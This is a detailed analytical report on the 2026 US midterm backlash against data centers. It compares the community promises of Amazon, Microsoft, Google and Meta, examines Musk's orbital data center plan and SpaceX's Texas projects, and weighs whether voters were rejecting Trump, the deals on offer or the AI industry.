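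Garman rejects the idea that data centers are driving up everyone's electricity prices, which he calls misleading and "convenient scapegoating". He says costs have risen in some states with many data centers, such as Illinois and New York, and fallen in others, such as Indiana and Mississippi. He mainly blames the age of the grid, where about 70% of power lines are more than 25 years old.

His examples show that a state can have many data centers without rising prices, but not how much data centers contribute where prices do rise, because a state's average price also depends on fuel, weather and how recently its utilities rebuilt their lines. Opponents' figures don't isolate the effect of data centers either. For example, the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, cites Bloomberg in *How to Rein in Big Tech’s Secret Data Center Deals* for a 267% rise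 in wholesale electricity prices near data centers over five years. That figure doesn't separate data centers from other causes, and wholesale prices make up only part of a household's bill.

Garman writes that prices go up where nobody expanded the grid before demand arrived. Data centers are a large part of that demand, so his explanation also concedes that they can contribute to higher prices. Amazon says it pays its share of the cost of expansion.

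**Water.** Garman says the average Amazon data center uses less than 13,000 gallons a day, about as much as 42 households, while a typical data center uses roughly 170,000. He says the often-repeated figure of five million gallons is false. Amazon's total in one state can still be large. AWS (2026) reports that it withdrew 263 million gallons in Virginia in 2025, or about 721,000 gallons a day. Some of its sites in Loudoun County have used reclaimed water for cooling since 2018, which spares drinking water. The company aims to be "water positive" by 2030, returning more water to communities than it uses in its direct operations, and says it was 75% of the way there at the end of 2025.

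Reuters' *Amazon to invest US$1 billion over five years* (2026) described the October announcement as a vow to tackle these effects on electricity and water. The change on secrecy may matter more to residents. Garman said Amazon holds open houses where it operates and no longer uses NDAs with the government agencies it works with on its projects. OpenAI made a similar promise a month later. Amazon's wording covers only government agencies, so the company might still ask a private landowner or an investor-owned utility to keep a project quiet.

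### Microsoft

Of the four companies, only Microsoft seems to have spoken publicly about its community promises after the vote. On 11 November, it outlined them for CBS News' *Microsoft data center in Washington state brings "a kind of boom"*, a report about the company's data centers in Quincy, Washington. These promises appear to be the ones Microsoft made in January.

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes five promises: to pay its way on electricity, replenish more water than it uses, create local jobs, add to the local tax base, and invest in AI training and nonprofits. On its Michigan web page, Microsoft calls the initiative a concrete step in line with its Datacenter Community Pledge. It is making the same promises in West Michigan, where it hopes to build. The promises cover data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates. As with OpenAI's compact,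 that wording leaves out buildings Microsoft rents from other companies.

While Amazon's Garman listed myths and corrected them, Microsoft began by acknowledging that residents don't want to pay for new jobs and taxes with costlier electricity or scarcer water. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told GeekWire that the industry "needs to work in some different ways going forward".

**Power costs.** Microsoft says it will ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, including new infrastructure. Large customers usually argue for lower rates, but Microsoft considers asking the public to pay unfair and politically unrealistic when the industry is so profitable. In Wisconsin, it supports a rate for "Very Large Customers" that would charge data centers the cost of the electricity they need. It has also contracted for 7.9 gigawatts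 of new generation in the wholesale market that covers much of the Midwest, which it says is more than double its current consumption.

Microsoft can only ask for such a rate, and regulators decide whether to approve it. This may be partly why Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) said it was unclear how the company would reach its goals.

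Microsoft aims to improve water-use intensity by 40% by 2030 across the data centers it owns. Intensity means water used per unit of activity, so total use can still rise. If Microsoft cut intensity by 40% and doubled its activity, it would use 20% more water. Its newest data center design, already in use in Wisconsin and Georgia, has closed-loop cooling that needs no drinking water.

The promise to replenish is more demanding, because Microsoft says it will restore water in the same water districts where its data centers use it. Microsoft compares fixing leaks in city pipes, as it has done around Phoenix, to putting money in a checking account, because people can use the water at once. It compares restoring wetlands to adding to savings. This matters to residents because a restored wetland won't help much if the city runs short of water next summer. Microsoft also promised to publish water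 use for each region where it has data centers. OpenAI has since promised figures for each site, which would be more useful to a town.

Microsoft has paid for water infrastructure in some places. It built a plant with the city of Quincy to treat and reuse cooling water, and it is funding more than $25 million of water and sewer improvements near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia.

Microsoft says a new data center typically brings thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. In Washington state, more than 1,300 skilled workers were building its data centers in January, and the company expected more than 650 employees and contractors to be running them by the end of 2027. Microsoft also signed an agreement with North America's Building Trades Unions to strengthen apprenticeships where it builds. The agreement also helps Microsoft politically because, as Curi notes, unions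 are among the biggest supporters of data center construction.

Microsoft runs a Datacenter Academy with community colleges and vocational schools to train people for permanent jobs. In southern Virginia, students practice on electrical and cooling systems taken from old data centers.

Microsoft promised not to ask towns to lower their property tax rates for it. None of the other three companies seems to have matched this. The promise does not cover the state sales tax exemptions that politicians such as James Talarico want to end, so Microsoft can still claim them when it buys servers.

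Quincy, a small farming town, is Microsoft's best evidence that tax revenue from data centers benefits a community. The company has built more than twenty data centers in the area since 2008. Over two decades, annual county property tax revenue rose from roughly $60 million to more than $180 million, and the town opened a medical center and renovated its high school. The share of residents below the poverty line fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. Poverty also fell nationally over those years, though by much less, and inflation accounts for some of the rise in revenue. Even so, Microsoft has a long record in Quincy, and OpenAI has nothing comparable yet.

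Construction jobs in Quincy have lasted for almost two decades because Microsoft kept building there. The usual complaint that these jobs are temporary is more likely to hold in a town that gets only one data center.

The plan's other, smaller commitments are AI courses for schools, terminals with AI tools in public libraries, grants to chambers of commerce, and a Microsoft liaison in each major data center community. The plan contains no promise about NDAs.

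### Google

News coverage between the vote and 5 December appears to contain no statement from Google about the results. This is weak evidence about its plans, since Curi reports that Google had also been making its case to the public before election day.

Google's clearest promise on power costs is the White House pledge. It acted on curtailment earlier than OpenAI, announcing agreements in August 2025 with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce the power its data centers use for machine learning when the grid is under strain. Both utilities later signed the expanded White House pledge.

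Under such agreements, the utility may not need a new power plant if data centers curtail enough of their electricity use. If a company instead pays for the plant, other customers' bills don't have to cover it, but a neighborhood still has to live next to it.

Google set a goal in 2021 to replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes by 2030. It doesn't appear to have promised to refuse tax breaks or stop using NDAs. The American Economic Liberties Project says Google, Meta and Amazon have used broad NDAs that bind public officials. Amazon says it has since stopped using NDAs with government agencies.

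### Meta

Meta also appears to have said nothing publicly about the ballot results by 5 December, though it had more reason to comment than most companies. Ohio voters broadly opposed new data centers, including Amazon and Meta projects, according to Law360's *Ohio Voters Limit Data Centers In Ballot Question Test*, and voters in Piqua removed three officials who had backed Meta's project.

The best-known local benefit from any of these companies' data centers is the teacher bonuses in Richland Parish, a rural part of northeast Louisiana. Meta is building its Hyperion data center there, and in July it announced an expansion to 5 gigawatts and $50 billion (Compton, 2026, *Meta expands Louisiana data center in $50B AI push, boosting rural community*). Teachers in the parish received bonuses of $50,935 each this year, up from a top bonus of $10,200 the year before.

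The teacher bonuses in Richland Parish came from a 1% local sales tax, not from Meta. The parish school board collects the tax, and its ordinance dedicates the money to teacher bonuses. When thousands of workers and contractors arrived to build Hyperion, taxable spending rose, the tax brought in far more, and the board divided the money among its staff. In July, *Teachers in Richland Parish are receiving huge bonuses due to tax revenues* (Gallinaro, 2026) also linked the bonuses to the construction.

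The fullest account is *Data Center Money Paid $50,935 Bonuses in Richland Parish*, from the Louisiana radio station 99.9 KTDY. The school system has paid $13.76 million in bonuses so far this year. Teachers, principals, counselors, administrators and the superintendent each received $50,935, and 124 support staff each received $17,472. If all of that money came from this year's sales tax, people and companies must have spent about $1.4 billion on taxable purchases in the parish.

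Curi expects companies to offer more payments like these. But the bonuses are a weak model for a corporate promise because they depended on an existing school board tax set aside for teachers. A town without one would get no such bonuses. The bonuses will also probably shrink once construction ends, and a local chamber of commerce director has said that sales tax revenue at this level may be temporary. Property taxes, as in Quincy, are a steadier source of revenue.

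The bonuses also led to a small dispute over secrecy. On 28 July someone asked the school board for records showing who had received the money. The board released them about two months later, after a lawyer from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press sent a demand letter. The official who handled the request had received a full bonus. Meta was not responsible for any of this, but residents worried about secret deals may not distinguish the board's conduct from Meta's.

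Meta prepared for political trouble mainly by hiring people with political connections. In January, it made Dina Powell McCormick its president and vice chairman. She had spent years at Goldman Sachs and served as a deputy national security adviser. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said she would focus on working with governments "to build, deploy, invest in, and finance" the company's AI and infrastructure, according to Axios' *Meta taps Dina Powell McCormick as president and vice chairman* (2026). In a Fortune profile, Austin (2026) describes her as using decades of bipartisan relationships to win Washington's trust.

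"Bipartisan" describes her contacts better than Meta's hiring as a whole. Meta also hired Bill McGinley, formerly the top lawyer at Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, as a lobbyist. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Former DOGE, Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist* (2026) treated his hiring as a sign of how close the company had grown to the Trump administration. Filings show that Meta paid him $120,000 for the second half of 2025.

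Contacts among Democrats have become more useful to Meta since the vote, because Democrats are about to take control of powerful committees in Congress. Those contacts help much less in Piqua, where a city commission and the city's voters make the decisions.

Meta's largest site in Ohio is in New Albany, a suburb of Columbus. It has been building Prometheus there, a data center of about one gigawatt that Zuckerberg announced in July 2025. Meta doesn't appear to have said since the vote whether it will change its plans for New Albany. Pataskala, Granville and Sunbury, all within about 20 miles, passed restrictions. A ban on new data centers in a neighboring town wouldn't close Prometheus, but it could limit where Meta expands.

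Meta has signed the same White House pledge on power costs and local hiring as the others. Since 2021, it has aimed to restore more water than it consumes by 2030. It doesn't appear to have made any promise about NDAs or tax breaks.

### The companies' promises and the winners' demands

The table compares the four companies' promises with what many of the winning candidates wanted. None of the promises in it was made after the vote. "Before" marks a promise made before 3 November, whether or not the company has kept it. Senator Elizabeth Warren's October report disputes that the major companies pay their full infrastructure costs. "Not found" means that no promise turned up, though the company may have made one somewhere less visible. The labor entries are marked "partial" because a promise to hire and train local people is not a promise to protect their pay or safety.

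| Demand | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for infrastructure | Before (White House pledge) | Before (January plan; White House pledge) | Before (White House pledge) | Before (White House pledge) |
| Bring their own power | Before (White House pledge) | Before (White House pledge) | Before (White House pledge) | Before (White House pledge) |
| Give up tax breaks | Not found | Before, in part (local property taxes only) | Not found | Not found |
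| Environmental protections | Before (2030 water goal) | Before (water replenishment in the same districts) | Before (2030 water goal; curtailment agreements) | Before (2030 water goal) |
| Labor protections | Before, in part (local hiring and training) | Before, in part (the same, plus a union apprenticeship agreement) | Before, in part (local hiring and training) | Before, in part (local hiring and training) |
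| Stop using NDAs | Before (with government agencies) | Not found | Not found | Not found |

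## Elon Musk's reply and the plan for data centers in space

Elon Musk responded to the election on X, which he owns, within hours of the polls closing. "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now," he wrote at about 1:12 a.m. Eastern time on 4 November. About a minute later, he guessed that his "election-interfering space lasers" hadn't worked this time. He didn't offer anything to communities that host data centers in either post.

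The order of the posts comes from Pearl's (2026) Gizmodo article, *If Musk Were Mad About the Election*. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Musk Says "Data Centers In Space Looking Pretty Appealing Right Now"*, gives the time as a little after 1 a.m., citing the news site 404 Media. The exact minutes come from the posts' ID numbers, in which X encodes the time of posting. Pearl reads the remark about space as a joke about governments becoming less friendly to data centers. That seems right, though Musk didn't mention the ballot measures.

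As of 5 December, SpaceX, its AI division SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Tesla appear to have issued no statement about the vote. The closest thing to a company position is what Musk, speaking as SpaceX's chief executive, told investors at a New York conference on 6 November. "The pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high," he said, according to *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference* (Rogers, 2026). His interviewer, the fund manager Ron Baron, didn't ask about the midterms, and Musk's response to the opposition was to propose building data centers in orbit. The White House pledge on power costs, which xAI signed in March, still seems to be his companies' main promise to ratepayers.

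### Musk's election spending

Musk was making fun of his own defeat. He had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Republican campaigns, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The published totals differ mainly because they cover different races or different periods:

| Total | Who published it | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| About $250 million | NBC News | Congressional campaigns only |
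| About $446 million | Politico | Probably leaves out the last donations |
| At least $474 million | CNBC | Later or fuller count, including $224 million in Texas |
| Nearly $500 million | Tom's Guide | Probably rounded up |

The NBC figure appears in webindia123's *Election-interfering space lasers didn't work* (2026), and the CNBC figure in Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). The highest figure is from Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk spent nearly $500 million on the midterms and lost big*. Whalen's *Post election, Texas is no longer Musk's 'AI oasis'* (2026) gives the $446 million figure and calls it the most that anyone other than a candidate has ever spent.

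That total probably comes from older filings. Politico had already reported "over $440 million" on 22 October (Hiar and Webb, 2026, *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX's hometown*). Federal campaign committees' last full pre-election reports were due that day and only ran through 14 October. Donations in the final three weeks could easily account for the missing $28 million.

One of the races Musk spent the most on was the Texas Senate race, where the Republican Ken Paxton lost to James Talarico. In October, Talarico had complained of a system that lets "one trillionaire" buy "his own personal U.S. Senator". Talarico opposes Musk on both personal and policy grounds, although the state legislature controls the sales tax exemption that Talarico opposes.

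None of this shows that Musk spent the money to protect data centers. Governor Abbott, a Republican, had himself halted data center permits six weeks before the vote.

### The case for building in orbit

SpaceX plans a network of satellites called Starmind that would carry AI chips, run them on solar power and send the results back to Earth. Musk told Baron that solar panels in space can always face the sun and collect 30% more power because no air blocks the light. They also need only a tiny battery, he said, since there is no night.

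The missing night matters more than the 30%. Over a year, a solar panel in a sunny part of the United States averages about a quarter of its peak output. In an orbit that stays in sunlight, the same panel would run near its peak all the time and produce roughly five times as much energy. (Only some orbits do this. A satellite on most low orbits spends up to a third of each lap in the Earth's shadow.)

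Musk also argues that there won't be enough power on the ground for data centers. He said that to add 200 gigawatts or more of computing a year, "you really need to go into space".

Putting data centers in space is a better answer to local opposition than a one-line joke makes it sound. OpenAI and Microsoft offer to pay for the burdens that a data center puts on a town. Even if the economics are doubtful, a data center in orbit would remove most of those burdens. It would draw no water from the town's aquifer and no power from its grid, and nobody would hear its fans. It would need no rezoning or annexation, so residents would have no council decision to overturn. The town would also get no property taxes or construction jobs, but most of the places that voted on 3 November seemed willing to do without those.

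To put data centers in orbit, SpaceX needs permission from one federal agency instead of dozens of councils. On 25 November, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, authorized up to a million SpaceX data center satellites. *Feds Approve SpaceX's AI Data Center Satellites* (Rabie, 2026) reports that this was the FCC's first approval of a full constellation of orbital data centers, and that Google and Blue Origin are also pursuing them.

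Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the FCC's approval, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Rabie writes that Starmind would increase the number of satellites in orbit roughly 50-fold. The FCC attached spectrum restrictions and safeguards against interference, but CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists congestion and technical feasibility among the open questions.

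### Launch costs, cooling and repair

Musk says computing in space will be far cheaper than on the ground "once you have a low cost per ascent to orbit", so his case depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. He expects Starship to cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of 100 or more because SpaceX will be able to reuse the whole rocket. When he spoke, SpaceX had not yet tried to catch the upper stage with its launch tower.

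A rough calculation shows how much depends on that factor. Suppose each kilowatt of computing needs 10 kilograms of satellite, which is optimistic, and launching a kilogram costs $3,000, roughly what customers pay on SpaceX's existing rockets. One gigawatt would then cost $30 billion just to launch, more than the $24 billion SpaceX expects to invest in the first phase of a data center and power plant in Texas. If Starship cuts the price a hundredfold, the launches would cost $300 million, a small sum next to the price of the chips. If it cuts the price tenfold, they would cost $3 billion, and the comparison with building on the ground would be close enough to depend on other factors.

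**Cooling.** A satellite can only shed heat by radiating it, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. A flat radiator at 60°C gives off about 1,250 watts per square meter, counting both faces. A satellite running 100 kilowatts of chips would need at least 80 square meters of radiator, and more in practice, because the radiator also absorbs some heat from the sun and the Earth. Its solar panels would cover about 300 square meters. The Starmind satellites will measure 70 to 75 meters, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), so the radiator and panels could plausibly fit. Cooling looks more like a problem of weight, and so of launch cost, than a physical barrier.

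Bode (2026), in *Elon Musk's Space Data Centers Are A Bunch Of Bullshit*, objects that data centers need constant maintenance and that their chips soon go out of date. He is a hostile critic, but the objection is sound. On the ground, a technician can replace a failed part in minutes. In orbit, SpaceX would probably abandon broken satellites and launch new ones, as it does with Starlink, its internet service. That works if satellites are cheap and each holds a small share of the computing. But if they last five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day, to keep a million working. It now has just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit.

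The license also falls short of Musk's ambitions. At 100 kilowatts each, a million satellites would supply 100 gigawatts. That is about as much as the projection OpenAI cites for all US data centers in 2030, but only half of what Musk talks about adding every year.

### What has flown, and when the rest might

Musk told Baron that SpaceX's rockets have carried two satellites with AI chips into orbit. One has an Nvidia graphics processor, the kind of chip most AI companies use. The other, launched recently, has one of Google's own AI chips and is part of Project Suncatcher, Google's research effort on computing in space. Neither is a Starmind satellite. Musk said that to the best of his knowledge both are "working fine". They are good evidence that such chips can run in orbit, at least for a while, but little evidence of what it would cost to run a million of them.

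Musk's forecasts are far more ambitious than the FCC's deadlines:

| Date | What should happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2027 | First Starmind launches | Musk ("I'm just guessing here") |
| 2028 | "Significant volume" | Musk |
| Early 2029 | Space is the cheapest place for AI | Musk, in February 2026 |
| 2029 | "Very, very large volume" | Musk |
| November 2033 | First satellite in orbit | FCC deadline |
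| 2035 | 10% of the satellites in orbit | FCC deadline |
| November 2038 | Half in orbit | FCC deadline |
| November 2040 | All in orbit | FCC deadline |

The forecast for early 2029 comes from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reposted on the forum Free Republic as *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (SunkenCiv, 2026). *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports the first and last deadlines. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports the two in between and adds that the authorization doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites.

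The deadlines are outer limits, so they are consistent with what Musk said, but they leave him a lot of room to be late. A company that barely met each one would have to launch the last 500,000 satellites in two years, or nearly 700 a day.

Even on Musk's own schedule, data centers in space won't help with the immediate problem. The first Starmind launches would come after the Texas legislative session in which Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants new data center laws. Until at least 2028, SpaceX will have to put nearly all of its new computing on the ground, where people can vote on it.

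### Memphis and Southaven

SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, partly because it leases computing to other companies, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Two ground-based data centers in the Memphis area, with an estimated combined capacity of one gigawatt, supply much of its computing. Vaughan, in *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk’s Texas Data Center Ambitions*, writes for The Information that Musk moved early in Tennessee and Mississippi and "reaped the rewards".

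Building that fast caused problems for some of the neighbors. The company finished its first Memphis data center in 122 days, and in September 2024 the site still lacked environmental permits, according to a summary of an NPR report that appears beside Whalen's article. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, said it had counted 35 gas turbines there without air permits. The company called the turbines temporary and said they complied with the law. That July, the county health department issued a permit for 15. In Southaven, just across the Mississippi state line, residents have complained about noise from turbines that power the company's expansion.

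The turbines do at least keep some of the demand off the local grid, as many of the winning candidates wanted.

### The Texas plans

Bickerton, citing The Information, writes that by July SpaceXAI had looked at several Texas sites for a data center that could match or surpass the two near Memphis. It was also considering converting warehouses. Vaughan notes that OpenAI and others are farther along in Texas.

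The most advanced plan is in Starbase, the small town on the Gulf coast where SpaceX has its headquarters. On 6 November, the day Musk praised orbit to investors, city officials posted a hearing notice for a tax break on a SpaceX data center and gas-fired power plant. Garcia (2026) reported the plan in the Texas Tribune article *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase*. SpaceX had applied for air permits in the area in September, so the timing of the notice doesn't show that the project was a reply to the vote.

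Brownsville removed the 444-acre site from its city limits earlier this year at SpaceX's request, and the land now lies within Starbase (Ardary, 2026, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center*). City records show that two of Starbase's three city commissioners work for SpaceX (Greenwood, 2026, *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*). Mayor Bobby Peden is the company's vice president for testing and launches in Texas, and Jordan Buss runs its environmental, health and safety work. Unless they recuse themselves, SpaceX employees will have a majority when the commission considers the company's request for a tax break. The arrangement resembles what voters elsewhere called secret deals, although Starbase has acted in public.

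SpaceX's air permit application covers 35 mobile gas turbines with a total output of about 748 megawatts. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) found that the filing caps emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, 1.14 tons below a federal permit threshold. Staying under a threshold is legal and common, but this margin is so small that residents have good reason to ask who will measure the emissions.

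Texas regulators resumed issuing data center permits on 16 November, according to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026). SpaceX therefore has a chance of getting its permit before Hinojosa takes office in January. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the rush, objects that the regulators did not tell the public they had resumed.

SpaceX asked Cameron County, which includes Starbase, to waive all property tax on the project for ten years. In November, the county's commissioners voted 3 to 2 against opening talks, according to *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026). A full waiver on $24 billion of property would at first save SpaceX $24 million a year for every 0.1 percentage points of the county's tax rate. Joey Lopez, one of the two commissioners who voted for talks, had wanted to see the figures before deciding, and he now considers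 the request dead. Starbase can still waive its own property tax, and its commission will consider doing so on 9 December.

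## Whether the vote was against AI, data centers or the president

How a company should respond depends on what voters were rejecting. If they were punishing President Trump, it can keep its plans and wait for the mood to pass. If they disliked the deals and sites on offer, it can look for better ones. But if they were voting against the AI industry, better deals may not win many of them over. Nobody had a chance to vote on AI itself. Dislike of the deals and sites fits the local measures best, while dislike of Trump explains more of the results in Congress.

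### A vote against President Trump

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, warned after the election against confusing "an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate". He said the results offered little evidence that voters wanted a crackdown on AI or data centers. Kovacevich is a former Google executive, and his group started with backing from companies such as Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) takes his statement from the technology site Ars Technica.

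The companies behind his group would like this to be true, but he has a good case. The president's party usually loses ground in a midterm. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists that pattern, high prices and the war in Iran among the reasons to have expected a Democratic victory, even though Garofalo works for a group that campaigns against the tech companies. *The great American techlash* (Ball, 2026) reports that voters in the exit polls named the economy and the cost of living as their leading issues, followed by corruption and the future of democracy. Only 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll called AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters.

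The CBS News exit polls help Kovacevich too. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted for Republican candidates, De Pinto (2026), in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, found. The issue evidently didn't make most of them switch parties. (Some had no reason to switch, because their own candidate also opposed data centers.)

Party loyalty also affects what people think of data centers. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by Barrett, Rhodes and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts, 76% of Democrats opposed building data centers in their communities, against 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Their paper, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), argues that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have cost them votes. Trump has praised data centers when almost no other national politician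 would, so some Democrats may dislike them partly because he likes them.

But dislike of Trump can't explain why 52% of Republicans were opposed. In June, the president of Utah's Senate, J. Stuart Adams, lost a Republican primary to Stephanie Hollist, who had attacked him for supporting a 40,000-acre data center project. Two county commissioners who had voted to approve the project also lost their primaries (The Daily Signal, *Are Republicans Souring on Data Centers?*, 2026). In Ohio, Nick Owens, an attorney and lifelong Republican, leads an effort to stop the state's largest data centers (Hsu, *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle*, 2026). Thirteen of 20 communities about to vote on bans or pauses were in Republican-led districts (Long, *Trump's AI push collides with data center backlash*, 2026).

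### Win rates in the governors' races

Kovacevich also said that Democrats running for governor who opposed data center bans won more often than those who supported them. He doesn't appear to have published a list of the candidates or explained how he classified them. Even if his count is right, it doesn't show that opposing a ban helped anyone, because the candidates ran in different states.

Suppose ten Democrats who oppose bans run in states where Democrats normally win nine races in ten, and ten who support bans run in states where Democrats normally win four in ten. Even if supporting a ban helped the second group win six races instead of four, the opponents of bans would still win more, with nine.

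Something like this may have happened in November. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia called for a halt to data center construction and ran in states where Republicans had long held the governorship. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who has courted data centers, ran as an incumbent.

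Many of the candidates who opposed bans on data centers were probably offering strict rules instead. In August, Shapiro imposed new rules on data centers after his Republican challenger accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). E&E News' *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers* describes his plan as an attempt to involve communities more and protect ratepayers. The advocacy group Climate Power counts at least 14 sitting Democratic governors who have acted or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, and nine newly elected ones who have promised similar steps, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

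In some states the Republican was the harsher critic of data centers. Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee in Wisconsin, ran ads against "data center David Crowley", his Democratic opponent. That makes it hard to count Democratic votes in that race as opposition to data centers, or Republican votes as support for them.

Wisconsin's Democratic primary is a cleaner comparison because both candidates were from the same party. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports that Crowley beat Francesca Hong, who had made a moratorium central to her campaign, by fewer than 4,000 votes. Public polls had put Hong ahead by double digits. The result is mildly encouraging for Kovacevich, but Hong is also a democratic socialist, and voters may have preferred Crowley for reasons unrelated to data centers.

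A better test would compare each candidate for governor with other Democrats on the same state's ballot. If supporters of a moratorium regularly got more votes than their party's candidates for lesser offices, the position probably helped. The sample would still be small. Before the election, The Information's *Candidates Backing Data Center Pauses Could Win* said up to 15 such candidates could win, and a single race changes the win rate in a group of 15 by almost seven points.

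### A vote against the terms and places on offer

Matt Sforza, a voter in Sunbury, Ohio, accepts data centers but doesn't want them beside schools and homes. Sunbury's 25-megawatt limit applies across the whole city and has left a planned Amazon project in doubt, according to Focal News' *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026). Voters couldn't make Sforza's distinction on the ballot, because stopping one site through the measure meant voting against every large site in the city.

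Many people probably hold a view like Sforza's. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at the firm Monument Advocacy, told Long that a person can support American leadership in AI and still have reservations about what gets built in their community. Crowley also argued from local preferences, telling Semafor that a statewide moratorium would take the choice away from towns that want a data center.

The reasons people give are mostly local. When Barrett and colleagues asked respondents to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned harm to the environment, including the loss of water, and 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) cites a March Gallup poll in which 72% gave environmental or quality-of-life concerns. The two surveys must have asked or counted differently to get such different figures.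 Candidates made similar complaints in their online posts, about electricity costs, land use, water and a lack of jobs, according to a Washington Post analysis described by the think tank Brookings.

The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. A post-election poll by Hart Research found that voters in battleground districts blamed data centers for higher energy prices more than they blamed oil and gas companies or Trump. NJTODAY.NEWS reported the result from a memo by Climate Power, which promotes clean energy and so had reason to publicize it. But *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes April polling that suggests many Americans worry more about what a data center would do to life in the community than about electricity prices.

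Both could be right, since a person can blame data centers in general for a high bill and object to a nearby one because of its noise. The difference still matters a great deal to the companies because their most common promise is to pay for their own power. If the Salata Institute is right, keeping that promise would not address the larger complaint. E&E News reports that in an early 2026 survey for Politico, many people who were open to a nearby data center would accept some extra cost, up to about the price of an Amazon Prime subscription. Because those people were already open to the idea, the finding is little help in predicting what would persuade an opponent.

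Secrecy is harder to assess. Many winning candidates wanted to end NDAs, but the published poll results mostly cover bills, water and noise.

Voters didn't clearly prefer the milder measures, which is a problem for this explanation because a town that wants better terms might be expected to keep the power to negotiate. Outside the Beltway's *A Bad Day for Elon Musk and Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that more than 60% of voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, chose to require voter approval for changes to an old General Motors site. In Hubbard, Ohio, more than three-quarters voted for restrictions, and Harwood rejected a measure that would only have added a review. The comparison is weak because the towns have different histories. Voters who would accept a good deal might also see a ban as safer if they doubt that their council would negotiate well.

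### A vote against the AI industry

Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, makes the broadest claim, calling the election a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview. He links the result to tech executives who have spent two years flattering Trump. He also cites Sam Altman's remark to Politico in October that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, likewise describes voters fighting back against tech oligarchs.

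The best evidence for this view is the exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote for Congress. Most of those people presumably don't live near a proposed data center, so objections to a particular site can't explain their answer. Ball concludes that voters rejected big tech almost as much as they rejected Trump's movement.

The poll doesn't show whether voters opposed AI or data centers. Ball paraphrases the question as asking how important the issue of "AI and data centres" was, while Reason and De Pinto describe the issue as AI data centers. If the question combined AI with data centers, the results don't distinguish voters who fear losing a job to AI from those who fear a higher electricity bill. If it asked only about AI data centers, it didn't measure opinion of AI at all. Either way, it measured how important the issue was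 to voters, not which side they were on, so a construction worker who wanted more data centers could also have answered "crucial".

The exit poll's 56% is compatible with the 3% in NBC's October poll because the exit poll let people call any number of issues a major factor, while the October poll asked for the single most important one. Reason adds that 3% is far more than anyone would have expected in 2024, and that people who named the cost of living may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

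Anger at the industry is also hard to separate from anger at the president. Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes a passage from The Atlantic in which the journalist Michael Scherer traces the Democratic turn against tech to Trump's second inauguration, where tech billionaires stood behind him. Battleground voters in the Hart poll agreed, 56% to 20%, that Trump and his party had given data centers priority over ordinary Americans.

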